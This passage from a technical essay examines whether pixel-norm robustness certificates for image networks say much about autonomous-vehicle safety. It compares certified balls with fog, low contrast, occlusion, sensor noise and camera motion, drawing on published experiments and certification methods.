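- Light compression fits if no single value moves by more than the radius. Errors tend to gather near sharp edges, so the worst value can be far off even when the average error is tiny.
- An attacker who can edit the digital image can make any change within the ball, including the worst one.

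Stickers, weather and changes of viewpoint rarely produce images that fit inside a small ball. A sticker replaces some pixel values completely, fog lowers the contrast of most of the scene, and a new viewpoint moves every edge. Durand and colleagues note that a ball large enough to contain the resulting images would also contain many that the physical change could never produce, which makes the proof fail. For the one-pixel shift in the first table, the L∞ radius would have to be 0.8, and a ball of that size also includes images in which every pedestrian has vanished.

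### The attacker that a ball describes

The attacker in a pixel-norm proof must be able to control the network's input, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who hacks into the vehicle's software could do this, as could someone who fits a device between the camera and the computer.

Such an intruder has little reason to stay within the limit. Nobody watches the frames in a driverless car, so the intruder could replace the whole picture, or bypass the network and send false commands to the steering. Keeping the change small makes sense only if a person or another program inspects the images and would notice a large change.

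A roadside attacker can't choose individual pixel values, and a sticker has to work from many distances and angles as the vehicle approaches. Certified defences against stickers exist, and they are designed for a limit on the area covered rather than on how much each pixel changes.

A norm also doesn't measure where in the image the change occurs. In *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks with a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. These attacks usually make large changes to a few values. When the researchers also limited each change to at most 32 grey levels, the attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success by spreading the changes over more values. The same L1 limit therefore allows attacks that look quite different and would require different access to carry out.

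### Why random noise outside the ball is usually harmless

The sensor noise in the first table has an L2 size of 3.9, almost twice the largest ImageNet radius, but it is usually harmless because of its direction. Suppose the nearest image with a different answer is at an L2 distance of 0.5, and the boundary between the two answers is nearly flat there. An attacker can reach the boundary with a change of only 0.5 by moving the image straight toward it. Random noise moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. Its movement along any one direction has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so reaching the boundary would take a movement of 50 standard deviations.

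The weighted-sum model gave a factor of about √n between an attacker's effect and that of random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds the same factor for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary curves little. For an attacker limited to m randomly selected dimensions out of d, the paper finds a factor of √(d/m), so an attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a change about 10 times as large as an attacker with access to all of them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the square-root rule holds for both uniform and Gaussian noise when the classifier is linear with random weights.

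Fog and low sun change many pixels together in a pattern that depends on the scene, so the changes don't cancel out as independent noise does. A network may therefore fail in such weather or lighting even though no attacker chose the pattern.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) points out that good results under random noise can hide how close the boundary is. Why it is so close is less settled. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews one explanation based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a class takes up less than half of all possible images, most images in that class lie close to its edge, and a very small average change per pixel value can push them out. But most possible images are meaningless noise, so the result does not by itself show that photographs of roads lie near an edge.

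In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the regions that real networks assign to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. For a standard ImageNet network, the estimate was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in that many directions passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to withstand attacks better, as this explanation predicts. This correlation does not prove that the dimension of the regions causes the vulnerability, and even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs.

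### Separating safe from unsafe corruptions

Since direction matters so much, a better measure might take it into account. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose one called Projected Displacement. It rates a change as dangerous if it moves an image towards known images of another class:

1. For an image x, take a set of stored training images from other classes. On ImageNet they used 50 per class, or about 50,000 in total.
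2. For each stored image z, find how far the change δ moves x in the direction of z. Count movement away from z as zero.
3. Divide that distance by half the distance between x and z.
4. Take the highest result over all the stored images.

Written as a formula, with u_z for the direction from x to z, the score is

PD(x, δ) = max over z of max(δ·u_z, 0) / (½·||z − x||).

If z is the only stored image and its L2 distance from the input is 100, a change of 50 directly towards z scores 1, and a change of 25 scores 0.5. A change of any size at right angles to that direction scores 0. Muthukumar and colleagues used 1 as the threshold between low and high threat.

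They tested the measure on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Many corruptions that leave the subject recognisable had L∞ sizes as large as the difference between photographs of different classes. No L∞ radius could therefore include them and exclude a change of class. A Projected Displacement threshold managed to separate most of them. These are scores for one photograph of a lionfish at the highest of the five severities:

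| Change | L∞ size | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an image of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

The measure works well for noise, blur and compression. But it rates fog, snow and strong brightening as high threats, although the picture still shows a lionfish. Muthukumar and colleagues note that severe weather effects tend to remove most of the useful signal. That is true, but vehicles have to operate in some fog and snow, and a measure that groups these effects with a change of subject is little help to engineers designing for those conditions.

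This measure would also miss the pedestrian. Erasing the daytime pedestrian changes the image by an L2 distance of 6.6, so it can't move the image more than 6.6 in any direction. If every stored image of another class is at least 100 away, the erasure scores at most 6.6/50, or 0.13, about the same as JPEG compression of the lionfish. The score would be high only if the stored images included almost the same scene without the pedestrian. One variant of the measure counts only changes inside the outline of the main object, but another network has to draw that outline.

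Muthukumar and colleagues also attacked six robustly trained ImageNet networks using changes of up to 16 grey levels. When they restricted the attacks to changes with low Projected Displacement, the best network's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. They interpret the gains as a sign that the restriction removes unsafe changes. But the gains may partly reflect a weaker attack, because they ran a standard attack first and adjusted its result afterwards. In L1 experiments by Shirian and colleagues, attacks that stayed within the cap throughout the search kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks trimmed at the end.

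### Whether similarity of meaning can be specified

Mangal and colleagues responded to criticism of norms by saying that no general measure of similarity in meaning can be formally specified. Tramèr and colleagues give a mathematical argument that supports this claim. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled image of each class and giving every new image the label of the nearest one. Finding such a distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification task.

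Measures that a network learns from examples also have this problem. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs of images that look different to people but that LPIPS, a widely used learned measure, rates as close. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds the opposite error, where changes too small for people to notice reverse which of two images a measure rates as closer to a third. *LipSim* (2023) presents a learned measure with provable robustness, so this second error can be limited. However, a proof that the measure is stable does not show that it agrees with people about what a picture contains.

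The reply is therefore convincing about similarity in general but less so as a defence of pixel balls, because an easily specified set can still contain the wrong images, as in the example of the pedestrian at night. Engineers could choose a radius so small that no relevant object can vanish within it. For the faint pedestrian, the radius would have to be below 0.03 in L∞, which would exclude the ordinary sensor noise in the first table.

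Vehicle engineers need to know how a network responds to particular changes, such as a camera tilted by up to two degrees or a scene that is 10% darker, so they don't need a measure that works for every pair of images. They can describe each change with one or two numbers and calculate the resulting pixel values. Durand and colleagues do this for camera movement when the object is flat, like a road sign or a runway. A perturbation set defined this way contains only images that the specified change can produce, so the true label is much more likely to stay the same across the set.

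## The argument that real errors come from lighting, occlusion and novel objects

Many critics of pixel-norm certificates accept that the proofs are valid but think that they address the wrong errors. A car fails to see a stop sign because of fog, glare or a parked van, they argue, and hardly ever because someone changed each pixel by two grey levels. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

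1. Most harmful perception errors have natural causes.
2. The images that result from these causes lie outside certified balls.
3. Robustness inside the balls does not make a network more reliable on those images.
4. Certificates are therefore weak evidence of safety.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had argued for the L∞ ball in 2014. They examined a scenario that many papers used to justify defences against small changes, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. This attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

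Wind blows road signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with road signs. Designers therefore need a control system that stays safe when sign recognition fails, whether or not an attacker caused the failure. Gilmer and colleagues doubted the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes to an image but does worse on ordinary stop signs.

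In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) similarly grants that training against norm-bounded changes can counter artificial tampering, but argues that it protects less against changes in lighting, background colour, contrast or weather. Some developers of verifiers also recognise the gap. The team behind the verifier Marabou proposed a benchmark on real-world shifts for the 2024 verification competition. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that researchers had studied such shifts less than norm-bounded changes.

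### A stop sign in fog, in the dark and behind an ambulance

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how natural conditions affect the detection of a single stop sign. In a driving simulator, a car approached the sign on a straight road at 30 miles (48 km) per hour. The researchers ran five detectors, including two versions of YOLO, on images from the car's front camera.

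The test was whether the detectors recognised the sign early enough for the car to stop. The researchers calculated the stopping distance in metres as

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, the car travels about 13.4 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs another 12.4 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), or 37.3 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The total is about 26 metres in the dry and 51 metres in the wet.

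Vassilev and colleagues required the average confidence of the five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. They ran 972 scenarios with different combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and occlusion, and then 1,056 more with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and the height of the sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. Many scenarios caused no difficulty, but in others the detectors recognised the sign far too late:

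| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 metres | Distance at which detection became reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hiding part of the sign | about 0 | under 13.55 metres |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | about 0.05 | 11–12 metres |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 metres |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree hiding part of the sign | 0.70 | about 8 metres |
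| Clear day, sign with altered colour, texture and contrast | 0.40 | about 8 metres |

The researchers used the dry stopping distance even in the rain, which made the test easier to pass. A car on a wet road would need to recognise the sign about 25 metres earlier.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and their average confidence did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. On a slower approach, at up to 10 miles per hour, the average was above 0.75 from about 28 metres. It then dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was roughly 10 metres away, and recovered by 7 metres. A detector's confidence can collapse and recover within a few metres without an attacker. Certificates for the earlier frames would probably not have covered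 the later ones, given the differences Gu and colleagues found between neighbouring frames.

These detectors were trained on a general collection of everyday photographs and used no lidar, radar or map, so a production vehicle may do much better.

### Thirty-two changes to a driving camera

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested a wider range of changes in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 types of image change from the literature and kept 32 that left a valid driving scene. To set the strongest level of each change, they increased it until they could no longer understand the picture, then went back one step. They tested the changes on a segmentation network and on a network that controls the steering and speed of a simulated car.

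The table gives averages over five levels of strength. The segmentation score is the average IoU between the predicted and true areas of each class. Without any change, this score was 0.66, and the car completed every test road in both simulators.

| Change | Segmentation score | Roads completed, Udacity simulator | Roads completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
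| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Fog filter | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow filter | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Shift of the whole picture | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Noise harmed segmentation far more than brightness or contrast did, but had little effect on driving. Snow stopped most drives in one simulator and almost none in the other. A ranking of natural dangers for one network may therefore be wrong for another, even one that performs the same task.

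Filters can also understate the effect of weather. When Lambertenghi and colleagues used a graphics engine's foggy versions of the same scenes, the segmentation score fell to 0.37, below the filter's average of 0.56. The score was 0.39 in rendered rain, but morning light, overcast skies and sunset did not lower the score. In a separate driving test on harder roads, the success rate was 64% in clear weather, 42% in rain, 35% in snow and 14% in fog.

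### Why the evidence does not show that natural causes dominate

Both studies show that natural changes can cause dangerous errors, but neither shows that they cause most of them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult conditions, so their tests don't measure the share of failures on the road. To estimate that share, they would have to weight each condition by how often vehicles meet it, as Zhao and colleagues do with the operational profile.

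Crash records have a different bias. Vassilev and colleagues mention accidents in which an automated vehicle failed to detect an object or misidentified it, but investigators concentrate on serious crashes, and an error that another sensor or a human driver corrects may never be recorded. Attacks could also go unnoticed, because if an intruder changed a frame by a few grey levels, the stored image would look normal and the result would look like an ordinary misclassification.

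Critics need to show only that fog, darkness and occlusion cause a substantial share of dangerous errors, not most of them. The simulator results and the two real drives are enough to support this weaker premise. If it is true, a safety case has to deal with these conditions, no matter how common attacks are.

### Novel objects and confident mistakes

Most natural changes lie outside certified balls, as the argument assumes, since only weak noise, slight exposure drift and light compression fit inside them. Novel objects raise a different problem. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes objects absent from the training data from familiar objects in a new context, such as a different background. A foggy picture of a stop sign has a fog-free counterpart that the network may classify correctly, but a picture of an object the network has never learned may have no such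 counterpart, because every available label may be wrong.

A certificate can make a mistake of this kind look trustworthy. For example, a classifier might have three labels, "car", "pedestrian" and "clear road", and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each margin. If a mattress lies in the lane and the classifier scores "clear road" 2 higher than either of the other labels, the certified L2 radius is 2/1 = 2, as large as any ImageNet radius in the earlier comparison. The radius is large whenever the network is confident, and Salvatore and colleagues showed experimentally that networks can be confident about images that mean nothing to a person.

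Agreement between several networks can mislead engineers in the same way. In the real drive at 25 miles per hour, the five detectors agreed closely at the stopping distance because all five had missed the sign.

Vassilev and colleagues write that the only known remedy for unfamiliar situations is to train on data from every possible road condition, and that covering them all is very hard. A larger certified radius does not fill gaps in the training data.

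### Random noise, where robustness usually carries over

The hardest premise to settle in this argument is that robustness to small pixel changes has no wider benefit. If networks with certificates were also more accurate in fog, engineers could use certified accuracy as an indirect sign of reliability, even though no proof covered fog.

For random noise, there is a close link. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started from a classifier with a flat boundary between correct and incorrect answers. If noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, below one half, the L2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is

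d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance from the image to the nearest error is about 0.23. Noise of this strength typically has an L2 size of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, about 24 times that distance.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. On one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

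A theorem shows that, for a boundary of any shape, if a share μ of an image's noisy copies causes errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 therefore cannot be robust beyond a radius of 0.23 on most noisy copies. To be robust on most of them at a larger radius, it must make fewer errors in noise.

Randomized smoothing calculates the certified radius from the network's answers on noisy copies of the image. A certified radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 means that the network gives the same answer for at least 97.7% of noisy copies, subject to the method's small chance of error. That noise is far stronger than what a working camera produces in daylight.

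The link can fail for networks with unusual decision boundaries. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L∞ attacks on handwritten digits classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, depending on whether its value is above a cut-off. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the cut-off, but large random ones often do.

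### Fog and contrast, where robust networks do worse

Ford and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of images corrupted at five levels of severity. The first network was trained in the ordinary way. The second, from Mądry and colleagues, was trained adversarially, which means it learned to correctly classify training images that had been altered to cause errors. The third was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, the basic training method for randomized smoothing. The table shows each network's average accuracy over the five levels.

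| Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
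| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of robust training improve the overall average, but they also bring large losses in fog and at low contrast. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clear images, which explains part of the loss. The adversarially trained network was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one in the lightest fog and 32 points less accurate in the densest (44.2% compared with 76.6%). At the most severe contrast level, the network trained with noise was right on 19.4% of images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

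Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency patterns alternate from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail, while low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image. Random noise contains much more high-frequency content than a typical photograph, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. If training against small pixel changes teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas of light and dark, the network should do better in noise and worse in fog.

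Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, always with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. In another test, they filtered out fine detail before the image reached the network. Like those training methods, this improved performance on noise and blur but worsened it on fog and contrast.

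Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy in fog. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. Real fog washes out the scene in a structured way, and training on random patterns with the same frequencies evidently does not prepare a network for that.

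Low contrast in fog creates the same problem for pixel balls as the faint pedestrian at night. If fog fades two different signs until their pictures differ by no more than the radius, a network that is robust on either picture must give both signs the same label. Training applies this requirement only to clear images, but a network that learns to ignore small differences there may also ignore them in fog, where they carry most of the information.

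### Certified networks on corrupted images

The networks in those experiments had no certificates. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks certified with randomized smoothing, using three training methods. They computed certificates for the corrupted images and calculated the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero when the network misclassified the image.

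The average radius fell relatively little under noise, pixelation and compression. Under brightness changes, fog, frost, snow and low contrast, it was up to 54% lower at the highest severity than on unaltered images. The proofs on the corrupted images remained valid, but they covered smaller balls or certified wrong answers. Because the measure combines smaller radii with lost accuracy, a 54% drop does not mean that the networks misclassified 54% more images.

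Sun and colleagues blame the training methods, because other networks kept high accuracy on the same corrupted images. The noise in randomized smoothing may reduce accuracy further. If fog cuts contrast to a tenth, an object that differed from its background by 0.3 now differs by 0.03, but smoothing still adds noise of the same strength to every copy of the image.

Sun and colleagues made training more varied by randomly altering the wave patterns in their images, and they trained the network to give consistent answers across the altered versions. On their CIFAR-10 tests, this improved the certified radii by 18.3% on average over other methods. Certification therefore does not have to mean poor results in fog, at least with randomized smoothing. The study did not cover networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

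### New photographs and neighbouring video frames

Computer-generated fog is still an artificial change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, including some that use unmodified photographs. Some of these photographs came from repeating the original ImageNet collection process, and others showed everyday objects in various scenes.

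A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that networks with higher accuracy on the original test usually do better on new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore used ordinary networks to predict the accuracy β on a new test set from the accuracy on the original one. They defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images).

If ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on the original test typically reach 63% on the new one, a network that scores 75% on the original and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

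On most of the natural test sets, networks specially trained for robustness did no better than their original accuracy predicted. Good results on artificial changes at best weakly predicted good results on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several of the natural test sets, and the gains were small. Three of the best networks gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points, and one trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

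Neighbouring video frames were the main exception. On the two video collections that Shankar and colleagues had assembled, networks trained to resist Lp attacks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But they started from a lower accuracy, as in Shankar and colleagues' own test. The adversarially trained versions of one common network design were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames of one collection, and 0.7 points less accurate on the other.

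For a vehicle, the final accuracy matters more than the size of the drop. The result still shows that robustness to small pixel changes can have some effect well outside the norm ball, which rules out the strongest version of the critics' premise, that it has no effect there.

### Training on the weather itself

These transfer experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use general photographs, many of them only 32 pixels wide. Robey's thesis provides some evidence from traffic signs. Robey first trains a generative network to change the conditions in a picture, for example by adding snow. Classifier training then includes a search for the changes that cause the largest errors, much as adversarial training searches a pixel-norm ball.

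After training on signs in light snow and similar weather, Robey's classifiers were up to 15 percentage points more accurate in harsher weather than the best alternatives, which included adversarially trained networks. Under difficult contrast or brightness, the advantage over adversarially trained networks reached 20 to 30 points. These are the largest gains, not averages, but they suggest that an engineer who needs a network for snow should train it on snow rather than on small pixel changes.

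The driving experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues support the same conclusion. They briefly trained both of their networks further on strongly altered images, then tested them in simulated weather that was not part of that training. The steering network's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. The segmentation score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain.

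Some of that improvement probably came from the extra data, because the added images also showed new roads and scenes, and both networks improved in clear weather too. Still, training on one kind of change can evidently help with another if the changes are strong and varied, but those in a small pixel ball are neither.

### What defenders of certificates can reply

Defenders can object that counting natural errors is the wrong way to assess a deliberate attack. A network that errs by chance on one frame in a million might err on every frame an attacker alters. Vehicles of the same model also run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands. Yan and Yin warn that adversarial examples could reach cars as malicious data through the networks that connect vehicles.

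The reply is sound, but it justifies certificates only against attackers who can alter the camera's data and keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a realistic attack in which the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. An attacker might prefer a subtle change because it is harder to trace, but could use a larger one if the subtle one failed.

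A second reply is that a network whose answer flips under a tiny change has a defect, whatever other errors it makes. Ordinary processing can trigger this defect without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures with heavy noise, and it classified 57% of them correctly. JPEG compression changed these pictures in ways that people find hard to see, but it reduced the network's accuracy to 10%.

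Tiny errors in lidar data can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) randomly moved the points in lidar scans by less than 2 centimetres, which is within the error that manufacturers state for their sensors. This changed the number of obstacles found by some well-known detectors by up to 17.5%. Not all of these changes are errors, and the input was a set of points in space, not an image. But the result shows that a detector can be unstable under the normal error of its sensor.

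The formula for a flat boundary shows roughly when the defect matters for cameras. Ford and colleagues found an error at an L2 distance of 0.024 from an ImageNet photograph of a panda. If the boundary there is nearly flat, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, would push the image across it with probability Φ(−2.4), or 0.8%. At 30 frames a second, that is about one wrong answer every four seconds. If the nearest error were 0.14 away, the smaller LipNeXt radius, such errors would practically never happen. Both estimates assume a nearly flat boundary, so engineers still need to test the network in noise.

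### Which changes the argument covers

Critics are right that fog, low contrast, occlusion and novel objects can all cause serious errors outside certified balls. In the experiments on fog and contrast, training against small pixel changes often made networks worse. For occlusion and novel objects, a certificate is no reason to expect a correct answer, and it can guarantee that a wrong answer stays the same under small pixel changes.

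The argument is much weaker for sensor noise, compression and some kinds of blur, where networks trained for pixel robustness were often far more accurate. Results for snow were mixed, and the training helped on neighbouring video frames, but overall accuracy fell. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the large networks in current vehicles, because most of the evidence comes from older classifiers and varied training data can change the outcome.

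An engineer choosing a certified network over an ordinary one should therefore compare the two in fog and at low contrast before using it on the road. Certified accuracy on clear images would not show a 30-point drop in accuracy in dense fog, and an average over many kinds of corruption could hide it.

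## Certificates for changes in lighting, camera position and covered regions

To certify networks against natural changes, some researchers keep the proof but replace the pixel ball with the set of images that one physical change can produce. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a parameter and a range, such as a camera that turns by 0 to 5 degrees.
2. For every pixel, calculate limits on its value as the parameter moves through the range.
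3. Pass those limits to a verifier, which checks that the network's answer stays the same.

### Brightness and contrast

Take a very simple network that reads two pixels and reports an edge if the first is more than 0.1 brighter than the second. Its margin is x1 − x2 − 0.1. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 0.1, so the network reports an edge. If the camera's exposure shifts both values by b, the margin becomes

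(0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) − 0.1 = 0.1.

The shift cancels out, so the network gives the same answer for every b from −0.4 to 0.4. At those limits, one of the pixels reaches black or white.

An L∞ ball that contains all of these images needs a radius of 0.4. But the network is robust only up to a radius of 0.05, because the margin falls to zero at (0.55, 0.45). The larger ball also contains images in which the second pixel is brighter, which no change of exposure could produce. A verifier can't certify the larger ball, and an engineer can't infer from that failure whether the network is robust to changes in exposure.

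The form of the limits in step 2 matters for the same reason. If the verifier receives only a range for each pixel, 0.2 to 1 for the first and 0 to 0.8 for the second, it must allow for the first being at its lowest while the second is at its highest. It can complete the proof only if the limits express both values in terms of the same b.

To change the contrast, the software multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by a factor c. The two pixels become 0.5 + 0.1c and 0.5 − 0.1c, and the margin is 0.2c − 0.1. The network stops detecting the edge once the contrast falls to half its original value, even though it tolerates large shifts in brightness.

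Uniform fog can be almost as simple. In the usual physical model, a share t of the light from an object gets through, and the fog adds its own brightness A:

new value = t·x + (1 − t)·A.

In a close crop of a road sign, everything is about equally far away, so t, the fraction of light that gets through the fog, is nearly the same for every pixel. Fog then lowers the contrast and shifts the brightness, and an engineer can certify a range of t. A whole street scene is harder because t falls with distance, so the calculation needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

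Verifiers handle changes in brightness and contrast well. Each pixel value is a linear function of the parameter, so the verifier can treat the change as an extra first layer, with two ReLUs per pixel to clip values at black and white. It can also divide the parameter's range into 100 small pieces and verify each one separately. This works for one or two parameters, but six parameters with 100 pieces each would give a trillion cases.

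The engineer still has to choose a range in which the correct answer stays the same. At c = 0 the picture is a uniform grey, so a network certified down to that point would give the same answer on a picture that shows nothing. These sets don't cover shadows, low sun or headlights, because those change different parts of the picture by different amounts.

### Turning and moving the camera

A new viewpoint moves the contents of the picture, so pixel values no longer change in a straight line. Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, deal with this for flat objects. Any two photographs of the same flat surface differ by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that converts positions in one photograph into positions in the other:

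H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹.

Here K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation and t is its movement. The vector n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the distance to the surface. To convert a position (u, v), the software multiplies the list (u, v, 1) by the matrix and divides the first two results by the third, which produces the effect of perspective.

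Suppose the camera yaws, or turns sideways, by an angle ψ. If u is a pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels, the pixel now shows what was originally at

u₀ = f·(f·sin ψ + u·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − u·sin ψ).

When the camera turns by an angle ψ, the central pixel shifts by f·tan ψ, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 1° moves the centre of the picture by about 17 pixels. The software calculates each pixel's new value by blending the four pixels nearest to the corresponding position in the original image.

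As the camera turns past a stop sign, a single pixel may go from black to white and then to grey. Durand and colleagues enclose this curve between straight lines:

1. They calculate the pixel's value at sample angles and fit lines below the samples. Between samples, a line may still rise above the curve.
2. They calculate a limit L on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If a line is too high by e₁ at one angle and by e₂ at another, and the angles are w apart, it is too high by at most (e₁ + e₂ + L·w)/2 anywhere between them.
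3. Where this limit is too loose, they halve the interval and repeat.
4. They lower the lines by the largest possible error, which puts them below the curve everywhere.

For example, suppose a line is too high by 0.01 and 0.02 at two angles 0.1° apart, and this error changes by at most L = 1 per degree. Between the two angles, the error is then at most 0.065. Halving the interval reduces the part of this limit that comes from L. Durand and colleagues derive the upper lines in the same way, then pass all the lines to the verifier VENUS, which they modified to accept limits that depend on the angle.

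The method extends earlier work by Ben Batten and others on rotating a flat picture, and takes 89% less time than that work did on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 5°. It is still slow for changes of viewpoint. On CIFAR-10, computing the limits for these changes took about 31 minutes on average, and the proof took another 41 seconds.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each collection. This table gives the share of cases that VENUS certified:

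| Camera movement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Certification becomes much harder as the range grows. For yaw on the digits, the certified share fell from 76% at 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues suggest splitting the range into smaller intervals, as others do for difficult proofs.

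They also trained a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its input images are only 32 by 32 pixels, because larger ones would be too hard to verify. On test images, it missed 26 of 187 visible runways. Of the images they checked, VENUS certified 16% against camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1°. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds.

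The runway classifier's training included pictures rotated by up to 10°, although it did not aim at robustness. Including these pictures was evidently not enough to make the network easy to certify.

### The conditions behind the geometry

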